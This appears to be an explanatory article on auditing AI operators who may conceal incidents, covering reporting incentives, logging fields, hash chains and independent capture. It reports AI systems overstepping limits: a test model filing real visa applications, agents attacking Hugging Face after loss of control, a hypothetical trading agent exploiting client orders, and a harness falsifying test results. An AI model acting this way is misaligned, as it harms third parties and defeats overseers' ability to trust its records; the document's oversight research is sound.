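# Auditing AI systems whose operators have reason to conceal: logs, reporting channels and the limits of self-reporting

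## What it means to audit a system whose operator wants secrecy

An AI audit is an independent, evidence-based check of whether an AI system and its operators comply with a law or standard, or match their own public claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes the audit from auditability, the conditions that make an audit possible, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The audited party usually controls those conditions and may lose money, secrets or freedom to act because of what the audit finds.

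The operator, sometimes called the controller, is the company or person that runs an AI system and holds its records. An auditor is anyone who checks the operator's claims, such as a regulator, a hired firm, a researcher or a court. A log, or audit trail, is a time-ordered record of what the system did, on what input and on whose instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log more loosely, as a record of events within an organisation's systems and networks, so a log could meet that definition without recording who gave the instructions.

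An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds, and a near miss is an incident without harm. Usage varies, so an event can count as an incident in one collection and not in another. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news articles, also includes events that nearly caused harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

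A self-report is the operator's own account of an incident, given to an authority, the affected party or the public. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing, either to outsiders or through an internal reporting channel, which lets staff raise concerns within the organisation.

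Suppose a brokerage runs an AI agent that trades with the firm's own money. The firm also carries out orders for clients, and a rule forbids the agent from using knowledge of what those clients are about to buy. An engineer changes a setting, and the agent gains access to the queue of waiting client orders. Over two weeks it buys shares ahead of 40 large client orders and sells them minutes later at a slightly higher price. To rivals and the regulator, the purchases look ordinary. They break the rule because the agent read the client orders first, and only the firm could have a record of that.

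### What the operator has and outsiders lack

The brokerage holds the log, the settings, the staff and the only copy of the agent. The settings matter as much as the software here, because the fault is in a permission and the agent's code never changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at leading AI developers. The same model behaves differently depending on its instructions, filters, memory and access to tools, and a developer typically keeps many versions, some of which the public never sees. An outsider who studies only the public product may therefore miss the version or settings that caused the problem.

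*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect full data on incidents in their own systems, but when the reports stay inside the company, nobody else can analyse them.

An operator may hold the records without having read them, though. Verma and colleagues list poor system logging among the obstacles to auditing, along with developers' habit of treating documentation as optional. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, the company claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The brokerage might likewise know nothing for two weeks,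 even though it could find out faster than anyone else by reading its records.

### Reasons for secrecy

Operators keep material back for reasons of six kinds: trade secrets, security, privacy, legal liability, competition and the wish to hide misconduct.

Operators can have lawful, well-founded reasons for secrecy, including trade secrets, security and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, observe that even ordinary query access can let someone infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or copy its abilities into a rival model. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

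Secrecy that limits liability or protects a competitive position more plainly serves the operator. A written account of a failure can become evidence against its author. California's case against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A firm that discloses while its rivals stay silent also looks worse than they do. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Whether a firm gains by reporting anyway depends on the penalties and the odds of discovery.

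A firm that hides misconduct can give legitimate reasons for its secrecy. If an auditor asks for the agent's log, the brokerage can truthfully answer that the log would reveal its trading strategy, the credentials for its computers, and its clients' names and orders. The lines that show the agent reading the client queue are mixed in with this information, which the firm is allowed to protect and in some cases must. The firm could refuse for the same reasons if the incriminating lines did not exist, so the auditor can't tell from a refusal whether they do.

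The lawful reasons for secrecy justify limits on who sees the material and on what an auditor may publish, but they don't justify withholding it from everyone. Companies routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out. An auditor can therefore test an operator's motive by proposing similar terms. If the brokerage worries about its clients' names, it should be willing to replace them with codes, or to let an auditor under a confidentiality agreement read the log on the premises. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as some financial auditing standards already provide. The test is only rough, because such arrangements cost money and a cautious lawyer may refuse them on behalf of an innocent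 client.

Even when an operator lets outsiders in, the terms of access can favour it. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information, which covers much more than secrets, including any embarrassing fact that has not yet come out.

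### Four routes to the truth

Someone who wants to know what happened at the brokerage can examine the records, test the agent from outside, rely on the firm's self-report, or hear from an insider.

The most direct way to find out what the agent did is to read its records. A complete log would show the agent opening the client queue and buying two seconds later, forty times. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) counts system logs, along with a model's internal parameters, as direct evidence of how a system behaves, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the company's word. But the firm decides what the log contains, how long to keep it and who may read it. The software may have recorded trades but not what the agent read. A routine clean-up may have deleted the file after 30 days, or somebody may have edited it. A tamper-evident log exposes later changes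 or deletions, but it can't prevent them or show events that the software never recorded.

External records are records of the same events held by someone the operator does not control. Here, the exchange has its own list of the purchases, and the clients know when they sent their orders. Comparing the two would show that the agent suspiciously often bought just before the firm's clients did. That would be good reason to open an investigation, but it would not prove that the agent read the queue, since an agent that was good at predicting demand would leave a similar pattern.

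Outside tests let the auditor choose the questions. The regulator might obtain black-box access, which is permission only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and could then feed the agent a simulated market and watch what it buys. However, the firm supplies the copy and its settings. If the test copy has no connection to the client queue, the agent will trade properly, and the result will accurately describe a configuration other than the one the regulator needs to examine. Even a faithful copy would show only what the agent does now, under test, not what it did during those two weeks.

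How much an audit can find despite a dishonest operator depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical audit | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of query access, plus the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months of partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, undisclosed systems, problems outside the samples |
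| 3 | Years of full access, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous verification, tamper-evident logging, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers |

A level 2 audit might catch the brokerage if the sampled logs happened to cover the right fortnight. In January 2026 the authors judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, so any audit an AI company could then buy relied to some degree on the company's honesty. A shallow check can even do harm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites a privacy assessment Google submitted that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of the company's services during the same period.

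The operator controls nearly everything about a self-report. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in late November that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its bounds. Laws can narrow that freedom. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists choices for their drafters, including who reports to whom, which incidents count, whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter can stay anonymous. Much depends on how severe an incident must be before the operator reports it, whether the law or the operator sets that threshold. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the state's mandatory threshold.

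The brokerage might report to the regulator that a configuration error briefly gave its agent unnecessary access to order data, and that it has corrected the error. Both statements would be true, but the report would omit the forty purchases. A self-report is strong evidence for what it admits, because few firms invent failures, but it is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

On the twelfth day, the engineer who changed the setting notices what the agent has been reading. She alone decides whether to speak, but the firm controls her job and how much of the system she can see. If she uses the internal reporting channel, the matter may stop there. If she goes to the regulator, she can name the date and the setting, and the regulator will know which part of the log to demand. Fear may keep her quiet. She may also be wrong, because a colleague may have approved the access for a purpose she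 never heard of. A US Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report such things. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Known incidents are a selected sample

If all four routes fail, the forty purchases will not appear in any statistics. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and create a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If, for illustration, 70% of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, about 12% would pass all six.

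The filters also favour certain kinds of incident. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not. The brokerage's clients each lost a fraction of a percent and do not know that an AI system was involved, so their case would not pass the detection filter.

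The number of recorded incidents can rise even when the systems are no more dangerous than before. It is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the rate of incidents per unit of use and the share of incidents that someone reports. If use grows by half and the reported share doubles, the count triples even though the incident rate hasn't changed.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the twelve described individual people. The rest were safety tests and composite stories, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

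Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that a single prolific contributor may submit many of the reports on a given incident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that companies' own disclosures rise with spending on detection, so a careful operator can look worse than a negligent one.

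Researchers would like to know the under-reporting rate, the share of reportable incidents that go unreported. They cannot calculate it from a count of reported incidents alone, because that count omits the unreported ones. California's complaint gives some indication of the gap at one company. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Even that figure could include only the losses of control that OpenAI noticed.

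### What each kind of evidence can establish

Other evidence has to supply what the counts omit. Economists can work out when a profit-seeking brokerage would stay silent, given assumptions about fines and detection, but not how many brokerages do. Technical results establish what a method of logging or testing guarantees under stated conditions, but someone still has to check that those conditions hold at the firm. Experiments are better for identifying causes. If researchers change who pays one group of auditors and leave the arrangement unchanged for another, they can attribute a difference in honesty to that change, at least in that industry.

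Studies of medicine, workplaces, finance and aviation can measure the rate of under-reporting where a second, independent record exists for comparison. They are grounds for suspecting under-reporting in AI, but not for estimating its rate. Legal texts set out what an operator must report, but they don't show whether it does.

Case reports from AI companies are the most direct evidence on this subject, but also the most prone to selection bias. One good case proves that a kind of failure can happen and shows how it was discovered. It does not show how often such failures happen, and it is only as reliable as its source. For instance, the figure of 80 losses of control comes from a complaint in which the California Attorney General recounts what OpenAI told the state, and the complaint's allegations are for a court to decide.

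## When an operator gains by reporting

An operator that discovers an incident can report it or keep quiet. Economists treat this as a comparison of two costs. Reporting costs the operator r, which covers legal fees, lost customers and any fine that follows the report. Silence costs nothing if the incident never comes out. If someone exposes it, the operator loses f in fines, damages and reputation, plus an extra penalty c for having concealed it. With p as the chance of exposure, silence costs p(f + c) on average, so a profit-seeking operator reports if

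r < p(f + c)

The table applies this to three invented incidents, with all costs in millions of dollars.

| Incident | r | p | f | c | p(f + c) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 10 | 0.24 | Conceal |
| Major and visible | 20 | 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 24 | Report |
| Major but hidden | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 4 | Conceal |

The two major incidents do the same damage and cost the same to report. The operator reports one and conceals the other only because outsiders are six times as likely to discover the first. A public list built from such reports would include the visible incident and miss the other two. The brokerage's forty purchases belong with the hidden incidents, although p rises once the engineer notices them.

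A regulator could make the minor incident worth reporting by raising p from 0.02 to 0.1, which brings the cost of silence to $1.2 million. If it raised c instead, c would have to exceed $48 million, because the operator expects to pay it only one time in fifty. For the hidden major incident, p would have to exceed 0.5 or c $170 million. Penalties that large may exceed what the law allows or the operator can pay, so improving detection is often more practical.

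### Lower penalties for operators that report

The regulator can also reduce r. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out by how much in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines a random share p of them and fines offenders an amount s. Anyone who would gain more than the average fine, ps, commits the act. The authority then offers offenders a smaller fine, r, for confessing, and they accept if r is no more than ps.

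Kaplow and Shavell propose setting r equal to ps. The expected fine for committing the act is still ps, so the scheme deters the same people as before. Offenders now confess, which saves the authority the expense of examining them. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a small fine for sure instead of risking a large one.

For the hidden major incident, s corresponds to f + c, or $40 million, and p is 0.1. The operator would therefore report if doing so cost just under $4 million in total. This discount of about 90% is less lenient than it looks, because a silent operator would expect to pay $4 million anyway. For the visible incident, the discount should be only 40%. Kaplow and Shavell apply the same reasoning to criminals who confess, arguing that the reduction in punishment should be larger when the police have less evidence.

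However, the regulator controls only part of r. If news of the hidden incident would drive away customers worth $5 million, waiving the whole fine would not persuade the operator to report it. The regulator would have to keep the report confidential, raise p or c, or pay for the information.

An operator might also confess to something small to hide something large. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of the model with several harmful acts. The authority most often examines people who report nothing, examines others less often the worse the act they admit to, and leaves alone those who admit to the worst. It reserves the maximum penalty for lying. An AI regulator using this scheme would most often audit the operators with the cleanest reported records, which it might otherwise be inclined to audit less.

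Handling reports also costs money, and for trivial harms it can cost more than the examinations the reports replace. This is an economic argument for requiring reports only above some threshold of harm.

Offenders often stay silent despite the discount for reporting. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, that offenders may underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, and that some know they are unusually unlikely to be caught, while others do not realise they have broken a rule. In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell judged that reductions for confessing were often modest, even where offenders who stayed silent were far from certain to be punished.

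### When silence counts as bad news

Customers can punish silence without a regulator's help. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers know that he has counted the apples. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have promised at least three. If he promises at least six, they conclude that there are exactly six. He can't gain by being vague, so he states the true number.

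Suppose five AI operators had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents last year, and customers assume that any silent operator had the average number for the silent group. That average is 20 when all five are silent, so the operators with 0 and 10 publish their figures. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the operator with 20 publishes. The average of the last two is 35, so the operator with 30 publishes. Only the operator with 40 is still silent, and everyone can work out its number. Economists call this process unravelling.

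In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters. But Milgrom pointed out that the model makes a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. In another version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer knows that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one shown, but not how much worse they are. An operator that publishes a few flattering test results for busy readers is in much the same position as this salesman.

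Unravelling breaks down when outsiders cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In one of his explanations, investors do not know whether the manager has any information. Some managers are silent because they know nothing, so managers with bad news can also stay silent and get what Jiang (2025), in *Disclosure models*, describes as the benefit of the doubt. Investors are suspicious of silence, but not enough to make managers disclose the bad news.

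A numerical example shows how much the doubt can protect operators. Suppose customers would score each operator's safety record from 0 to 100 if they could see it, with every score equally likely. Only half the operators have examined their own records, and the rest have nothing to publish and no way to prove it. Customers give every silent operator the average score of the silent group. Informed operators then publish scores above about 41 and hide lower ones. An operator with a score of 30 gains about 11 points by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from one that never checked. If nine in ten operators had examined their records, the cut-off would drop to about 24. If all of them had, and customers knew it, the cut-off would be zero and unravelling would be complete.

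It therefore helps if outsiders know whether an operator has information, even if they don't know what it is. In a later model, presented in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A verified statement that the brokerage reviews its agent's log every week would have a similar effect, because the brokerage could no longer pass off its silence as ignorance.

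A further difficulty is that an operator with no AI incidents has to prove that something did not happen, whereas the seller with a full box can simply open it. From outside, the operator's silence looks the same as that of an operator hiding forty incidents. Unless an auditor can confirm the clean record, the best operators cannot distinguish themselves from the others, and unravelling never starts.

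### The incentive not to look

The reporting inequality applies only to an operator that knows about its incident. Liability can also discourage the operator from finding out. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) studies companies that are criminally liable for their employees' offences. A company that monitors its staff deters some offences, but it also uncovers others and produces evidence that leads to fines. If the second effect is large enough, higher fines lead the company to monitor less.

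During a costly environmental review, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled in its Colorado brewery was giving off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure. The agency would never have known about the violations without the review, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000).

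Pfaff and Sanchirico model a firm that must investigate before it can repair the harm it causes. Investigating makes detection more likely because it leaves behind documents and informed employees. In one of their examples, the chance of detection is 30% for a firm that has investigated and 15% for one that has not. If the harm is worth $10 million, the regulator sets the fine at $33.3 million so that a firm that has investigated expects to pay the full $10 million. A firm that has not investigated expects to pay $5 million.

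Society would gain from a $6 million repair. But the firm would spend $6 million, plus the cost of the investigation, to avoid an expected fine of $5 million, so it prefers not to investigate. A $15 million repair isn't worth making, and investigating would only double the firm's expected fine. In both cases the firm investigates too little.

Raising the penalty for concealment can make this worse, because an operator that never learned of an incident cannot have concealed it. For the minor incident in the table, an operator that doesn't know pays an average of only $0.04 million, which is p times f. An operator that knows pays an average of $0.24 million if c is 10, because it will conceal the incident, and $1 million if c is 50, because it will report it. The higher penalty leads an operator that knows to report, but it also raises the amount saved by not knowing from $0.2 million to $0.96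 million. An AI company could avoid learning of incidents by deleting logs early or by never assigning anyone to read them, and either choice would also lower p.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to charge more for ignorance. In the $10 million case, the fine would be $33.3 million for a firm that had investigated and $66.7 million for one that had not. The average fine would then be $10 million for both, and the firm would gain nothing by staying ignorant. The obstacle is that a regulator usually can't see whether a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes:

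- **How the regulator found out.** Violations that come to light through revealing documents carry lower fines, because a firm that investigated is more likely to have such documents. In the worked example, the fine is eight times the harm without a document. The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its sums balance only at one and a third.
- **Whether the firm disclosed.** Only a firm that has investigated can make a verifiable disclosure. However, a firm may disclose its lesser violations in the hope that the regulator will leave the serious ones alone.
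- **Whether the firm would have made the repair.** The regulator adds a fine for any harm that the firm would have found worth repairing had it known. This punishes useful ignorance directly, but the regulator has to know what repairs cost.

AI systems may make the underlying problem easier to solve. If a rule requires an operator to keep and review logs, an auditor can check whether it has done so, and the regulator can fine the operator for missing records without first proving that an incident occurred.

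### Punishment and amnesty

After the Hugging Face breach, some commentators warned that punishment would lead companies to hide AI incidents. Buie-Moltz quoted one of them in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (July 2026): Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school. Laseter thought the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities for fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

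The inequality supports him on one kind of punishment, a fine that the operator pays whether or not it reports. Such a fine adds its full amount to r, but only p times that amount to the cost of silence. If the regulator imposes a $15 million fine of this kind for the major, visible incident, reporting costs $35 million and silence costs $33 million, so an operator that used to report will conceal.

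The remedy is to penalise operators more for staying silent than for reporting. If the regulator charged operators that reported $9 million and kept the $15 million fine for those it catches, reporting would cost $29 million and the operator would report again. With no penalties at all, an operator would have little reason to report. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker, also quoted by Buie-Moltz, draws a similar lesson from product recalls, where firms need encouragement to disclose defects and credible consequences if they fail to act.

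Amnesty waives the whole penalty instead of reducing it, and critics object that this rewards misconduct. Suppose an operator could save $3 million by skipping a safety test, and that this would lead to the hidden major incident. If the expected penalty is $4 million, the operator runs the test. If it knows that reporting will cost it nothing, it skips the test, reports the incident and keeps the $3 million. Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that corporate liability also deters individuals by expressing society's condemnation, which a regulator gives up if it closes the case once the operator confesses.

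Defenders of leniency can reply that it need not be complete. Kaplow and Shavell's discount leaves the expected penalty unchanged, so the operator in this example would still run the test. Under its 1995 audit policy, which Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of a violation if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60 and took steps to prevent a repeat. The firm also had to come forward before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify. These exclusions limit abuse, but they remove the reward in the cases where outsiders most need a report.

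Industry wanted more than reduced penalties, and by 2000, 21 states had given some legal protection to the findings of self-audits. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes a form of this privilege that keeps confidential audit documents out of court and away from opposing parties. Such a privilege makes it safer for a firm to audit itself but gives it no extra reason to report what it finds, and it may deprive victims of evidence. For AI incidents, a penalty discount that depends on disclosure therefore serves the public better than a privilege that doesn't require it.

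Setting the discount is harder than defending it, because the regulator has to estimate p, the chance of discovering the hidden incident. If it estimates 0.3, it will ask for $12 million from an operator that expects to lose only $4 million by staying silent, and the operator won't report. If it estimates 0.1 when the true chance is 0.3, the operator will report but pay only a third of the penalty that should have deterred it.

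### What the models leave out

The simplest models treat the operator as one person who knows the odds and cares only about money. In a company, the manager who decides whether to report may be the one who approved the faulty setting, and could lose their job by reporting even if it would save the company millions. Pfaff and Sanchirico chose to treat the firm as a unit, whereas Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed how liability rules affect a company's efforts to police its employees.

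The inequality also treats each incident separately, but a report may lead investigators to other incidents, supply evidence for a lawsuit, or earn trust that helps the operator later. A small company near bankruptcy may ignore a $170 million penalty because it could never pay that much. The models assume that reports are truthful, but a real report can mislead by omission, as the brokerage's would.

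The figures in the table are invented, so they do not measure how often operators conceal, and other plausible figures would reverse the results. It is also too easy to explain any decision afterwards by assuming a high or low r. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the victim had already detected the intrusion, so p was high, but outsiders did not know the company's other costs.

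Later experiments with polluting factories tried to test predictions of this kind. Reduced fines for self-reporting are common for pollution, but a researcher named Sun told the business school ESMT Berlin that even there, how to apply the principle efficiently is still poorly understood.

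## What logs can prove and what they leave out

A regulator can fine an operator for missing records only after someone has decided what the records must contain. To judge the brokerage, the regulator would have to reconstruct each of the forty purchases. Eight kinds of information make that possible, and the table shows how a complete log might record one purchase.

| Field | Example | What it tells the auditor |
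|---|---|---|
| Input | Client order 17, for 50,000 shares | What the agent knew |
| Model version | Agent 2.4, with its code and tool versions | Which system acted |
| Instructions | "Trade for the firm's own account" | What task it had |
| Tool call | Buy 5,000 shares at up to $20.10 | What it tried to do |
| Output | Exchange confirms 5,000 shares at $20.08 | What happened |
| Permissions | Read access to the client queue | What it was able to reach |
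| Human approval | None | Whether a person agreed |
| Time | 10:00:07 | In what order events occurred |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar list. They record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, because software in between may alter or block the action. They also record which agent passed a task to which other agent. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), without such links no single log captures a decision that several agents made together.

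A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events it contains. Even a complete ten-year list of the brokerage's trades would not show whether the agent had read the client orders first.

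Approvals need particular care because the agent's own software often records them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The log entry shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account. Zhao proposes that the server record each approval with the exact details it covers. Zhao also examined a draft internet standard for agents. Its seven minimum log fields include the action requested but not its details, such as who would receive the email.

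### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Even a log with all eight fields is weak evidence if the operator can edit it unnoticed. Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

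In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from its text and the previous entry's hash. Here are three entries from the brokerage, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58:00, engineer opens client queue to agent | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 10:00:05, agent reads client order 17 | a3f1 | 7c09 |
| 3 | 10:00:07, agent buys 5,000 shares | 7c09 | e45b |

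Suppose the firm later changes entry 2 to "agent reads public prices". The hash of entry 2 becomes 1d88, but entry 3 still contains 7c09, so the two entries no longer match. The firm can repair the chain by recomputing entry 3, which now ends in 90b2 instead of e45b. The new chain is consistent, and only someone who already holds e45b can tell that the firm rewrote it. The operator therefore has to give its latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, which engineers call anchoring. A real hash is typically 32 bytes long and doesn't disclose the log's contents.

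Anchoring also protects the end of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain alone revealed nine of the changes but not the one to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who used them in 1991 to prove when a document existed. Schneier and Kelsey (1999) protected logs on computers that an intruder might take over. Their logging machine secures each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key and destroys the old one, so an intruder who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's entries. The method protects less against operators, since one that secretly kept the first key could forge every entry.

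Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the last anchored hash. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, the operator can prove that B is in the log by supplying the hash of A and the joint hash of C and D. The auditor hashes B, hashes the result together with the hash of A, hashes that result together with the joint hash, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

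That proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor sees only the entry in question. This weakens the brokerage's argument that it can't show its log without exposing all its clients.

Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a type of Merkle tree that yields a short proof that a later version of a log contains the earlier version unchanged. Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees at internet scale, in public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

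These methods prove that an entry was in the log when the operator anchored it and has not changed since, but not that the entry is true or that the log is complete.

### Events that never reach the log

Zhao proves the limit by comparing a history in which the brokerage's agent never reads a client order with one in which it reads forty and the software records none of the reads. The log is identical in both cases and every hash is correct, so no method that examines only the log can establish that the agent followed the rule. But a single authenticated entry showing that the agent read a client order and traded on it would prove that the agent broke it.

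Gaps of this kind occur without any intent to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for the model and usually writes the log. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with an OpenAI model, the record looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

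The remedy is independent capture, which means recording the same events outside the harness. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the agent started programs and changed files. They then altered 66 of the harness's records by removing, changing or inventing a passage. Comparing the harness's records with the outside ones, under rules fixed in advance, exposed 64 of the alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. In an earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers lengthened its list of permitted differences, after which it flagged one.

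Independent capture works only if the agent cannot get around the recorder. Dai and colleagues cut off every network connection that bypassed it, which is easier in a laboratory than in a company whose agent uses dozens of services. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, but they have not built this, and they state that their current design does not guarantee that every event reaches the log.

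A log's value as evidence also depends on who runs the recorder. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest and only the harness may misbehave. If the brokerage ran both the agent and the recorder, a dishonest manager could switch off both. The exchange's list would reveal a purchase missing from the log but not a missing read, because the client queue is on the firm's computers. To capture the reads independently, the firm would have to route access to the queue through an outside company, which would then see confidential orders.

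### False entries at the source

A hash chain can reveal that a log entry was changed after it was written, but not that it was false from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding tool aider and made the tool falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but an outside ledger exposed the falsification each time.

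Reading a record more carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. On a separate set of 115 records, each altered in one place, a model from Anthropic flagged 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered versions, but also 42% of the originals. People, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the originals.

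When the brokerage's agent uses a model from another company, that company may hold its own copy of each request and reply, which can help an auditor check the brokerage's logs. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. An AI developer that runs its own model has no such outside copy, because it is both provider and operator.

An independent record also has to be made close enough to the event. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing software test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of messages to and from the model contained the false result. A separate record of each program's exit code revealed the change in all 11 cases and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. For the brokerage, the model provider could confirm only that the agent had received client order 17, and the exchange could confirm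 only the purchase. The auditor has to obtain and combine the two records, and the firm may have to pay both companies to keep them.

### Different logs for different auditors

An operator could keep two chains, one for its lawyers that includes the client-order reads and one for the regulator that omits them. Each would pass every check on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such forks at ten points in a log. Verification detected none of them without anchoring, but it detected all ten when the roots were published, because the second version's roots didn't match those already public.

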